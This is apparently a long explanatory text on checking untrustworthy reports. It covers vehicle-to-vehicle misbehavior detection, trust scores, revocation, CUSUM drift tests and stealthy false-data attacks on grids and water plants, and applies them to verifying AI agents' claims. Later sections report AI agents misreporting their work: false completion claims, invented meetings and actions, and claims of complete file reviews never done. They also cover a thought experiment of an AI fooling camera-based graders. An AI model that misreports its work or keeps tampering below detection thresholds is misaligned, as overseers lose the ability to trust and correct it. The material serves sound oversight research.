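The fault may also be in the receiver, since a misaligned radar could produce readings that conflict with the messages from every car ahead. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020) concludes that misbehavior detection cannot avoid the risk of accusing honest senders.

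### Combining different checks

A second kind of check often adds more than repeating the first, because it is less likely to share the same fault. But some checks reveal more than others. A claimed position within radio range could still be wrong by hundreds of meters, while a clear radar reading can show almost conclusively whether the claim is true.

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in 2001, takes this into account. It expresses the result of each check as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the report is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. ETSI mentions a research system that uses it to combine a radio range check with lists in which cars name their neighbors. A common rule for combining two independent results is

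belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

uncertainty = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Here b is the belief and u the uncertainty from each check. Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. In this example, the position is within radio range, but the radar finds no car there:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio range | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Radar | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
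| Combined | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

A simple vote would end in a tie. Here the radar prevails because its result is less uncertain.

The rule works less well when two confident checks contradict each other. If one has a belief of 0.80 and the other a disbelief of 0.80, the combined uncertainty is only 0.11. Yager's rule, an alternative, counts contradiction as uncertainty, giving 0.16 for belief, 0.16 for disbelief and 0.68 for uncertainty.

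*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies Yager's rule to reports of hazards such as accidents. It weights each report by the sender's trust score, the sender's distance from the hazard and the report's age. The receiving car decides once belief and disbelief differ by at least 0.10, and waits for more reports until then. If the difference is still below 0.10 when the car reaches the hazard, the car acts on its best guess.

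In simulations, cars that could wait missed 9.5% of hazards, compared with 10.6% for cars that had to decide at once. Waiting also reduced unnecessary detours from 9.7% to 8.0%.

### Trust scores and penalties caused by noise

A trust score summarizes a sender's past reports. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's system, when a car witnesses a hazard, it rates other cars' reports of that hazard. A central authority combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each sender. If a car's score stays below 0.35 for 100 seconds, the authority revokes the car, meaning that other cars stop accepting its messages.

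The system has an optional plausibility check against senders who lie about their position. The receiver uses the radio signal to estimate the sender's distance, with a typical error of 20%. It drops a report if the claimed position is more than 550 m away, or if the claimed distance is more than twice the estimate. Failing the check does not lower the sender's trust score. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tried penalizing failures but rejected the idea because noise made honest reports fail, which reduced trust in honest vehicles.

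The system's settings may explain this. An honest report fails the second condition only if the estimate is less than half the true distance. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of the true distance, that happens about 0.6% of the time. But if 20 cars receive the same report and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one rejects it is about 12%. Trust also falls up to five times as fast as it rises, so occasional penalties could outweigh many accurate reports.

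Leniency also has a drawback. With this tolerance, a sender that claims to be closer to the receiver than it is fails the second condition even less often than an honest sender does.

Attackers can also use a trust system against honest cars by giving them bad ratings, which van der Heijden and colleagues call bad mouthing. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's comparison, the trust system HTEMD revoked 80% to 100% of honest cars when 40% of all cars were attackers who gave false ratings. It revoked no honest cars when attackers sent false reports but rated others honestly. These figures come from a reimplementation that did not reproduce all of HTEMD's published behavior.

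Abasıkeleş-Turgut's own system gives less weight to raters who often disagree with the consensus. If every honest rater has credibility c_h and every attacker c_a, the consensus is safe as long as the attackers' share of the raters is below

c_h / (c_h + c_a)

If all raters have equal credibility, the mechanism works as long as fewer than half of them are attackers. If honest raters have a credibility of 0.8 and attackers 0.2, the limit rises to 80%. Above the limit, honest raters lose credibility for disagreeing with the attackers, instead of the other way around.

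The system revoked 1.3% of honest cars on average and 20.7% in the worst case. Even without attackers it revoked 0.3%, or 3,000 cars in a fleet of a million. It was less accurate against attackers who lied only while their own score was safely above the revocation limit. With a quarter of the cars attacking this way, its F1 score for revoking the right ones fell from 0.95 to 0.56. The cars' decisions about hazards did not get worse, because these attackers had to be honest most of the time to protect their scores.

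### Reporting a sender to a central authority

One car observes another only briefly, so European plans leave lasting sanctions to a central misbehavior authority. The current standard for reporting to that authority is ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies an American format.

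A report has to contain the suspicious messages, with their original signatures, and state which checks they failed, so that the authority can verify the accusation itself. The table combines the 2026 standard's requirements with the 2020 study's assessment of how easily a dishonest reporter could invent the evidence.

| What the reporter found | Evidence in the report | Could the reporter have invented it? |
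|---|---|---|
| An impossible value in one message | The signed message | No |
| A contradiction between messages from one sender | At least two signed messages | No |
| A conflict with a map | The signed message and, if required, the map data | Partly: the map may be wrong |
| A conflict with another car's message | Signed messages from both | Partly: the other car may be an invented one |
| A conflict with the reporter's own sensors | The signed message and, if required, the sensor readings | Yes, easily |

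A reading from a car's own radar is the weakest evidence for the authority, which has only the reporter's word for it, even though it may be the best evidence for the car's driver. ETSI describes a proposal to list some of the cars within the reporter's radio range, with priority for those nearest the misbehavior, so that the authority can look for reports from other witnesses. In the 2026 standard, an optional intermediary can also run diagnostics on the reporter, which might reveal a misaligned radar.

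Reporting is too slow to prevent a crash. A car may upload its reports hours later, over Wi-Fi at home or at a charging station, and doesn't wait for the authority's decision. Until the authority acts, each receiver has to protect itself by dropping suspicious messages.

### Revocation and milder responses

The authority has several options once it has identified the source of a problem. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an association of car and telecommunications companies, describes these:

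| Response | Effect on the car | How the car returns to normal |
|---|---|---|
| No action | None, but the authority keeps watching | Not needed |
| Update | The manufacturer repairs the car or changes its software | The update fixes the fault |
| Pause in new certificates | The car can use its existing certificates until they expire | The authority resumes issuing them |
| Partial revocation | Receivers get a list of certificates to reject | The car gets new certificates |
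| Full revocation | Receivers reject all the car's certificates from a set date | The car needs a new series of certificates, which is more costly |
| Withheld activation codes | The car cannot unlock the certificates it has stored | The car gets a code, at little cost |

Doing nothing can be the right choice. If an investigation takes a week and the fault lasts less than a day, a sanction would come too late. 5GAA also suggests tolerating misbehavior that does little harm or that receivers can easily filter out.

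A pause in issuing new certificates is the mildest sanction and also the slowest. The first European certificate policy required only this method and let cars store certificates for up to three months, so a malicious car could keep sending validly signed messages for that long. A revocation list works faster, but every receiver has to download and search it, and a list with millions of entries could slow down even the most capable devices.

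A suspended car also needs a way to be reinstated. Depending on the case, 5GAA suggests automatic reinstatement after some time, a remote software test, an inspection by a technician, or new hardware. The white paper notes that no specification yet defines when to use each response, so authorities could treat similar cases differently.

### Changing pseudonyms

Trust scores depend on recognizing the same sender over time, which pseudonyms are designed to make difficult. Abasıkeleş-Turgut avoids this problem by giving every simulated car a permanent identity. The system took an average of 288 seconds after the first attack to revoke an attacker. If cars changed pseudonyms every five minutes and the authority could not link the old and new ones, many attackers would start again with a clean record before being revoked.

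The reporting car needs privacy too. ETSI's 2020 study proposes that a car that detects continuing misbehavior send one report, collect more evidence and then send a second report that refers to the first. If the car has changed its pseudonym in between, it has to leave out the reference because that would link its two pseudonyms, so the authority may treat the reports as coming from two different cars.

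Revoking a car completely requires finding all its pseudonyms. The 2026 standard requires a report format that does not let the authority link a pseudonym to a car's long-term identity, so the authority needs help from other parts of the certificate system. In the American proposal that van der Heijden and colleagues describe, revocation reveals a key that links the car's certificates. The driver of a wrongly revoked car could therefore lose privacy as well as access to the network.

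### Responses to an AI agent's failed claim

A company can also grade its responses to an AI agent, so that the more disruptive ones require more evidence. For the warehouse agent, the steps might look like this:

| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost if the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | One failed check | The agent has to report again |
| Ask for a new observation | One failed check, or two checks that disagree | A short delay |
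| Fall back to a safe state | An unresolved conflict about something that could cause harm | Work stops |
| Withdraw a permission | Repeated failures at one kind of task, confirmed by different instruments | People have to do the task |
| Retire the model version | The same failure in several copies whose instruments work | Every site loses the version, including for tasks it does well |

If the camera showed a gap under the loading door, the software would drop the agent's claim that the door is closed and read the door contact. Another picture from the same camera would help if a passing forklift had blocked the view, but not if a permanent shadow looked like a gap. If the camera and contact still disagreed, the alarm system would treat the door as open and call the guard. All of this can happen without deciding whether the agent is reliable.

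The base rate of false claims may be very different for AI agents than on the road. In the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, 26% of Claude Code's completion claims were false. A check with the same 90% recall and 2% false positive rate would reject 234 false claims and 15 true ones out of 1,000, so about 94% of its alarms would be right. One failed check would then be good evidence against the claim. If a better agent made only one false claim in 1,000, only about 4% of the same check's alarms would be right. The company therefore has to reconsider its response rules when the agent improves.

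Pseudonyms need not be an obstacle with AI agents, because the company can give each agent a permanent identifier. But the identifier can hide a change of model. Unlike a car that has only changed its pseudonym, an agent whose model has been updated may be a different sender, even though its identifier is the same. A trust score earned by the old version is weak evidence about the new one, so the log should record the model version, instructions and tools behind every claim.

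### Faults shared by copies of a model

Car manufacturers already distinguish between a fault in one device and a fault in a whole series. According to 5GAA, a workshop can easily repair a single faulty device, but if the whole series is defective, the manufacturer has to find the cause and develop an update.

An AI model is closer to the second case. If 200 warehouses use the same version, all 200 agents have the same learned weaknesses. Replacing a failed copy with another is therefore unlikely to fix a fault in the model, and a failure in one warehouse is a reason to check the others.

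Agreement among copies is weak evidence for the same reason. If three copies look at the same picture and all report a closed door, they may all have mistaken the same shadow for the door's lower edge, as cameras running the same software might.

Copies can still differ, because each has its own instructions and history. When Bai and colleagues showed the final images to GPT-6 Astra in a new conversation, it recognized 81% of the false claims that Codex had made while running the same model. A fresh copy is therefore a useful first check, but further copies would probably miss many of the same 19% that this one missed, whereas a door contact does not depend on the model's reading of the picture.

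Before retiring a version, the company should find out whether the model caused the failure. The cause may instead be a badly mounted camera, a wrong instruction or a faulty tool in one building. Engineers can replay the recorded inputs to other copies and repeat the test with corrected inputs or a different model. They need many runs, because a model's answers can vary. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, ten replays will miss it about 35% of the time.

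Pooling records from all the sites can reveal a shared fault sooner. Two false door reports a month in one warehouse may look like bad luck. Across 200 warehouses, that rate gives 400 cases a month, enough to show whether most involve the same type of door. The company could then withdraw the agents' permission to operate that type at every site and let them continue their other work.

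## False reports that pass every physical check

Trust scores, penalties and revocation all begin with a failed check. A sender whose error stays below the threshold in every message never fails a check, even though many small errors can add up to a large one.

### Drift below the threshold

The simple speed check in *VeReMi*, at its strictest setting, accepts a difference of up to 2.5 m/s between a car's reported speed and the speed implied by its reported positions. Suppose a car drives at 25 m/s and reports that speed correctly, but moves its reported position forward by 27.5 m every second. The difference is exactly 2.5 m/s, so each message passes. After ten seconds, the reported position is 25 m ahead of the car. The loosest threshold that van der Heijden and colleagues tried, 25 m/s, would allow a gap of up to 250 m in the same time.

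A Kalman filter doesn't help detect these false reports, because its predictions drift along with the messages it accepts. Accusing a sender after five failures in ten messages doesn't help either, because the reports pass every check.

A car's reported position can also drift without anyone falsifying it. In a tunnel without satellite reception, a car may estimate its position by adding up its own movements. If its wheel sensor reads 2% too high at 25 m/s, the estimate is off by 30 m after a minute. The reported speed and position come from the same sensor, so they agree and the residual is zero.

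### Adding up the residuals

When the residuals are small but persistent, a receiver can detect the drift by adding them up. The usual method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total S for each sender:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

Here rₖ is the residual of message k, and δ is an allowance that the test subtracts for each message. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the test raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Engineers set δ a little above the average residual of honest senders, so that S keeps falling back to zero for an honest sender.

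The table compares an honest car with the drifting one, each sending one message a second. The allowance δ is 1.5 m/s and the threshold τ is 5 m/s.

| Message | Honest car: residual | Honest car: total | Drifting car: residual | Drifting car: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
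| 6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after six seconds, when the reported position is 15 m ahead of the car.

The test limits drift but does not eliminate it. If N messages have raised no alarm, their residuals add up to at most τ + Nδ. With these settings, the reported position can be at most 95 m off after a minute, compared with 150 m under the single-message check. In the long run, the undetected error can grow by δ per message, here 1.5 m. Engineers cannot set δ to zero, because the noise in honest reports would then add up and trigger an alarm.

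Some versions of the test keep the sign of each residual and run separate totals for positive and negative errors. Random errors in opposite directions then largely cancel, which allows a smaller δ, but a constant fault does not cancel. A car whose speed sensor reads 9% too low reports 25 m/s when it is driving at 27.5 m/s, and produces the same residuals as the drifting car even though its positions are correct. The alarm shows that there is a persistent error, but not whether it is in the speed or the position.

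### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

Operators of water plants, factories and power grids face the same problem when someone tampers with a sensor or a pump. Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues (2018) review methods for detecting such attacks in *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. Like the checks on vehicle messages, these methods compare each reading with a model's prediction.

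*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) shows how a good detection rate can mislead. The experiments used a room-sized water treatment plant that keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. The researchers first tried simple attacks. In one, the pump ignored commands to stop and reported that it was off. A test that judged each residual separately missed this attack, but CUSUM detected it and every other attack in that first round, a detection rate of 100%.

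The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always keeps the test's total below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, whatever the threshold. But staying undetected also restricts the attacker, since the false readings have to remain close to the model's predictions. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure a detector by two other quantities:

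- the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause
- the expected time between false alarms

The operator estimates the time between false alarms by running the test on normal data and dividing the duration by the number of alarms. Three alarms in eight hours give an average of 160 minutes. This figure is easier to interpret than a false positive rate. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm every 100 seconds if the test runs ten times a second, but about one every six weeks if it runs once an hour.

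Lowering a detector's threshold reduces the damage it allows but causes more false alarms, so one detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same frequency of false alarms.

This approach also changes how engineers should tune a vehicle check. Andrade Salazar and colleagues leave the threshold in VCADS adjustable and suggest that a commercial version could optimize it, for example with machine learning. If the optimization uses a fixed set of recorded attacks, the result is little evidence of how well the check would catch a sender who adapts to the new threshold.

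### What better models and better tests achieved

In the water plant, a pH below 5 damages membranes, pipes and sensor probes. The adaptive attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the test used a linear model, but needed more than five when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. No model could prevent this indefinitely, so the better model only gave operators more time to notice the problem some other way.

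The results for a water tank were more encouraging. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker who makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one therefore needs a gap of 0.3 m to cause an overflow. Predicting the level is simple:

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the tank

Urbina and colleagues calculated 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. When the test judged each residual separately, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and these caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, the operator could keep the gap below 0.3 m with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough for only about three alarms. CUSUM did better than judging residuals separately in nearly all comparisons.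 The great majority of earlier studies they reviewed had used separate tests.

In recordings from a large American water utility, the researchers found pairs of signals that rose and fell almost in step. Modeling both signals together left less room for false readings than modeling one alone, provided the attacker controlled only one of them.

It also matters whether the attacker controls the sensor or the equipment. In simulations of a power grid, the attacker manipulated the machinery that regulates the grid's frequency, but the frequency readings stayed correct. A controller that responded only to the current error let the frequency settle away from the intended 60 Hz. One that also added up past errors brought it back to 60 Hz, although the temporary deviation could still be large. When the attacker falsified the sensor readings instead, the lasting effect was the same with either controller,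 because neither could correct an error that didn't appear in its readings.

### When several meters are wrong together

Coordinated errors can be harder to detect than drift because they may leave every residual unchanged. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved this for power grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

A grid's control center cannot measure everything directly, so it estimates the state of the grid from many meters. In the simplified DC model, the state is the list of voltage angles at the grid's connection points. The model relates the state to the meter readings by

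z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state and e is the measurement noise. H is a matrix with a row for each meter and a column for each angle, and its entries depend on how the lines connect and how easily they carry power. The control center finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates what the meters should have shown in that state. It suspects bad data if the overall difference is too large:

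‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Suppose three identical lines connect three points in a power grid, and each line carries 10 MW per degree of difference between the angles at its ends. The angles are 0° at point 1, −2° at point 2 and −5° at point 3. The angle differences along lines 1–2 and 2–3 add up to the difference along line 1–3, so the power must add up the same way.

| Meter on line | True readings | One false reading | Two coordinated false readings |
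|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| 2–3 | 30 MW | 30 MW | 40 MW |
| 1–3 | 50 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Do the readings fit together? | Yes, with point 3 at −5° | No, 20 + 30 is not 60 | Yes, with point 3 at −6° |

If one reading is false, the best-fitting state still misses each of the three readings by 3.3 MW. Two coordinated false readings allow a perfect fit, but the estimated angle at point 3 is then wrong by one degree.

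In general, if a is the list of errors added to the readings, the residuals stay the same whenever

a = Hc

for some change c in the state. In words, the errors match the changes that the meters would show if the state really had shifted by c. The control center then estimates x̂ + c instead of x̂, and the error cancels out of the residual:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings match a state the grid could be in but isn't. Lowering the threshold τ enough to reject them would therefore also reject the correct readings. The constant position offset similarly goes undetected because a car could really be driving at the false position.

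In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that such errors always exist for anyone who controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of angles to estimate. The example has three meters and two unknown angles, so controlling any two meters is enough. Far fewer than m − n meters can be enough if they are well chosen. In a model grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, changing one chosen state variable by a specific amount usually required controlling only ten meters.

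Doing this to a real grid is difficult. The attacker needs to know how the grid is currently connected, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to alter meters that are often in guarded substations. The DC model is also only an approximation, particularly for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd. The researchers leave open how the attack would affect a working grid.

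The result also affects the gate that Rafy designed for an AI agent's commands to a grid. Even if its model has no errors, the gate depends on correct data about the grid's current state. If that data comes from coordinated false readings, the gate may approve a harmful command even though its calculations are correct.

### How many meters need protection

A control center can restore detection by protecting some meters against tampering, for instance by encrypting their readings. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, show that protecting a set of basic measurements, which together determine the whole state, is both necessary and sufficient. In the three-point example, any two meters form such a set, since their readings determine the third. If the control center protects only one meter, an attacker can still falsify the other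 two so that all three readings are consistent.

The number of protected meters must therefore equal the number of angles to estimate, which may be more than a few. In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg (2010) found that the standard grid with 14 connection points, the size Rafy also used, needs 13 protected meters out of 54. Protecting a single meter hardly increased the effort an attacker would need.

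Choosing carefully which terminals to protect can reduce the number that need protection. Each connection point has a terminal that sends several readings, and Dán and Sandberg found that protecting all the readings from four of the 14 terminals was enough. Another set of four still let some false readings pass the checks, even though every connection point had a protected terminal at it or next to it.

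Partial protection can help less than expected. In a grid with 118 terminals, complete protection required protecting 34 of them. Even when nearly that many were protected, an attacker needed only a few of the unprotected terminals to make an undetected change.

### When the AI system can affect the sensors

Comparing readings doesn't help if the attacker controls all of them. Urbina and colleagues point out that someone who controls every sensor and actuator can drive a plant into any unsafe state while keeping the residuals at zero, apart from noise. An AI agent that runs a building may have nearly this much control as part of its normal job.

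In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment to explore the problem. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the system's work from camera images. If the images show the diamond, it may be safe, or something may have happened to the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

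The system may have information that shows whether the diamond is still in the vault, because it planned the actions and can predict their effects. People could therefore train it to answer that question, but they would be grading its answers from the images. The system could earn good grades either by reporting what its own information implies about the diamond or by predicting what a person would conclude from the images. Both methods give the same answers when the images are accurate, but misleading images also mislead the graders, who then reward the wrong answer.

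More training examples of the same kind cannot distinguish the two methods, just as more readings that fit H cannot distinguish two possible states of a grid. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered various training methods and, for each one, described a case in which it could fail.

The final images in the robot experiments by Bai and colleagues usually showed the failure, but in the vault thought experiment even a perfect reading of the images gives the wrong answer. The thought experiment shows that good grades from people who see only the sensor data are not evidence about cases in which the data are wrong. It does not show that any existing system behaves like the one in the vault, or how likely such behavior is.

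*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) later turned the problem into tests, using four text datasets whose examples come with several measurements of an outcome. When all the measurements indicate success, the task is to tell whether the outcome occurred or something interfered with the measurements. The paper's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. Because the examples are text, the results are limited evidence of how well the methods would work with cameras and door contacts.

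An agent can also affect a sensor without meaning to deceive. Suppose the warehouse agent switches off the lights in the loading bay to save electricity, and the camera software mistakes the dark doorway for a closed door. The agent's report that the door is closed then agrees with the camera, and both are wrong. The condition of separate control is not met here, because the camera depends on lights that the agent controls.

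### Sensors outside the agent's reach

A company can prevent much of this by keeping some measurements out of the agent's control. Protecting only the sensor is not enough, because the agent might also change the lighting, the camera's direction, the software that interprets the image, the clock or the stored record. The agent may need to read the measurements, but it doesn't need permission to change them.

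The grid results suggest how to choose the protected sensors. The company can list the facts that matter for safety, then check whether the protected readings would establish them even if every other reading were false. For the loading door, a contact wired directly to the alarm system establishes whether the door has met the frame. Ten protected temperature sensors would not help establish that. If the contact might be stuck, the company also needs a protected sensor that fails in different ways, such as a light-beam sensor with its own lamp, aimed across the doorway.

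Zhu and Cai argue that an agent that runs a laboratory but can use only approved procedures behind interlocks may be more trustworthy than an apparently less consequential agent with unrestricted network access and credentials.

### Measurements that nobody announces

Taking extra measurements at unpredictable times makes it harder for errors to occur only in facts that nobody checks. In *Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022), Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita apply a similar idea to power grids by having the control center randomly choose which sensors to use for its estimate. Random selection helps because coordinated false readings are hardest to detect when whoever sends them knows which other readings they have to match.

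In the warehouse, software that the agent cannot see or influence could pick 5% of completed jobs at random and send a person to check them. If the person never makes a mistake, the chance that n false reports all go undetected is 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for a single false report, 36% for 20 and about 5% for 60. Random inspections are therefore useful against a recurring problem, but a job that could cause serious harm the first time needs a protected measurement every time.

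The inspections also show how often the regular sensors are wrong. If a person finds the door open after the camera and the agent both reported it closed, the company has found a fault that it could not have found by comparing the two reports.

### Limits based on possible harm

Engineers who base a threshold only on the noise in honest reports know how many false alarms to expect but not how much damage an undetected error could do. A poster by the same group, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (2016), sets the goal of avoiding undetected safety violations while keeping false alarms to a minimum. For the water tank, for example, the threshold follows from the 0.3 m between the level where the inlet closes and the level where the tank overflows.

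The limit on drift makes this calculation possible for an agent's reports. If D is the total error that would cause harm, the number of reports N between direct measurements has to satisfy

τ + Nδ < D

Suppose an agent adds a chemical to a tank in doses and reports the amount each time. Each report is checked against a flow meter, with an allowance δ of 2 liters per dose and a CUSUM threshold τ of 10 liters. An excess of D = 50 liters would be dangerous. After 19 doses, the undetected error could be up to 48 liters, and one more dose could bring it to 50. A protected level sensor should therefore measure the tank after at most 19 doses. If its reading matches the reported total, the count of doses can restart from zero, with D reduced by the level sensor's own error.

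Sometimes no number satisfies the condition. With the settings in the car example, τ alone allows an error of 5 m, which is more than a lane width. The test could detect a large drift, but it could not confirm that the car is in the lane it reports. The receiver would need a more precise independent measurement or would have to avoid decisions that depend on the exact lane.

If better measurements are too expensive, the company can change the equipment so that an undetected error does less harm. A mechanical float valve can close a tank's inlet at a safe level, whatever the agent or the electronic sensors report. The water plant that Urbina and colleagues used had a drainage system, so they could let the tank overflow without flooding the room.

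## Claims that physics does not limit

A mechanical float valve limits the harm from a false report about a tank, but many reports from AI agents do not concern a physical system that could have such a safeguard. An agent may report that it has read a contract, tested a program or obtained a customer's agreement. This suggests an objection to the whole comparison with vehicles. A car cannot jump 300 m between two messages, so a receiver can reject a report of such a jump without collecting other evidence. An AI agent can write any sentence, and writing a false one takes no more effort than writing a true one.

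But a dishonest car can also transmit any number, including a position 300 m down the road from its true one, and the signature will still be valid. Physics limits how the car moves but not what it broadcasts. Similarly, an agent can write that pallet 208 is in bay 4 whether or not it is, but the pallet can be in only one place.

The comparison is also weaker because an agent's claims may concern anything. A car's message describes a few continuous quantities, and the same equations of motion relate them for every car, so engineers can write the checks once. No equation relates "all tests passed" to "the customer agreed", so somebody has to build a separate check for each kind of claim an agent makes.

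Many of these claims also have no residual, meaning no amount by which they are wrong. A reported speed can be off by 1 m/s or by 40 m/s, so a receiver can set a threshold for the error or add up small errors over time. Neither method works on a claim that a customer agreed to something, because the claim is either true or false. Counts are an exception, since an agent that reports five emails when there were three is wrong by two.

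### Evidence that could refute each kind of claim

The table sorts agents' claims by the evidence that could show them to be false.

| Subject of the claim | Example | What could refute it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical state | "The loading door is closed" | A door contact or camera | A faulty sensor, or one that the agent can affect |
| A rate or resource | "I read all 600 pages in two seconds" | The clock, the data moved or the energy used | Work that took long enough but was the wrong work |
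| A past action with a tool | "I ran the tests" | A log of tool calls | An action that ran but did not achieve its purpose |
| A calculation | "The invoices add up to $48,210" | Repeating the calculation | Wrong inputs, which give the same wrong answer again |
| Another person's decision | "The supplier accepted the price" | The supplier's own answer | An ambiguous answer or a later change of mind |
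| A forecast | "The truck will arrive by 22:30" | The outcome | Everything until the outcome is known |
| A reason or intention | "I closed the door to save heat" | A record showing that the agent had no temperature data | The real cause, if the agent did have the data |

A single sentence may contain several of these claims. If an agent reports that it tested the pump, that the manager approved the restart and that the plant will be running by noon, a checker has to read the tool log, ask the manager and wait until noon to see whether the plant is running.

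Some claims can be rejected without a record of what happened. An agent can act only through its tools, so if none of them can perform a claimed action, the claim is false. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an example. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It could search the web, send messages, keep notes and change prices. On the night of March 31, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A list of the agent's tools would have been enough to reject both claims.

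The agent's notes from the same episode also described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Such a meeting was possible, because the agent could exchange messages with people in the company. Refuting the claim therefore required checking the message log or asking the staff.

Also in April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that this OpenAI model had claimed to run code on a laptop it did not have. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, quotes a user who was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal when o3 claimed to have made several phone calls in eight seconds. Even an agent that can make many calls at once would struggle to get an answer from a restaurant in that time.

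The list of tools has to stay current, because an agent that gains a phone line or a delivery robot can truthfully make claims that used to be impossible.

Limits on data can be tighter than limits on time. A model has to receive a file's contents to read it. If the files in a review contain 400,000 tokens (word fragments) and the log records that the model received 90,000, it read at most 22.5% of the material. Energy gives a similar limit. A computer that draws 500 W at full power uses 5 kWh in ten hours, so a meter reading of 1 kWh would refute a claim that it ran a simulation at full power for that long. But as with the robot that stood still for 95 seconds, an agent can use enough data or energy without doing the right work.

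### Files that agents claimed to have read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' accounts of what they had read with a log of what they had received. The researchers gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were short enough for each model to process all of them at once, and the researchers did not break any tools or withhold any files.

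A file counted as opened if the agent had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what six of the models reported about their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share |
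|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a complete review, but it usually didn't report that its review was incomplete. A program that tested only the claims in a report would catch 8 of Grok-4.6's 62 misleading reports. To catch the others, the program would also need a list of everything the agent had to read.

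The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew about the gap.

The claims also gave little indication of how much an agent had read, since agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In a separate experiment, agents had to hand parts of the job to other agents. More reviews were complete, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, were still misleading.

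As with the fire door on the pallet's route, the log is stronger evidence against a claim than for it. An agent did not read a file if none of its lines reached the agent, but an agent that received one line may have skipped the rest. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines.

The percentages may not apply to other work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and spread the evidence over many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected the comparison between models.

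### Real work and false conclusions

Even a complete log may not show whether the work achieved what the agent claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined recorded conversations between software developers and agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim about the agent's work that the records contradicted or did not support. The developers had volunteered their logs and worked on public code, so the rate in companies may differ.

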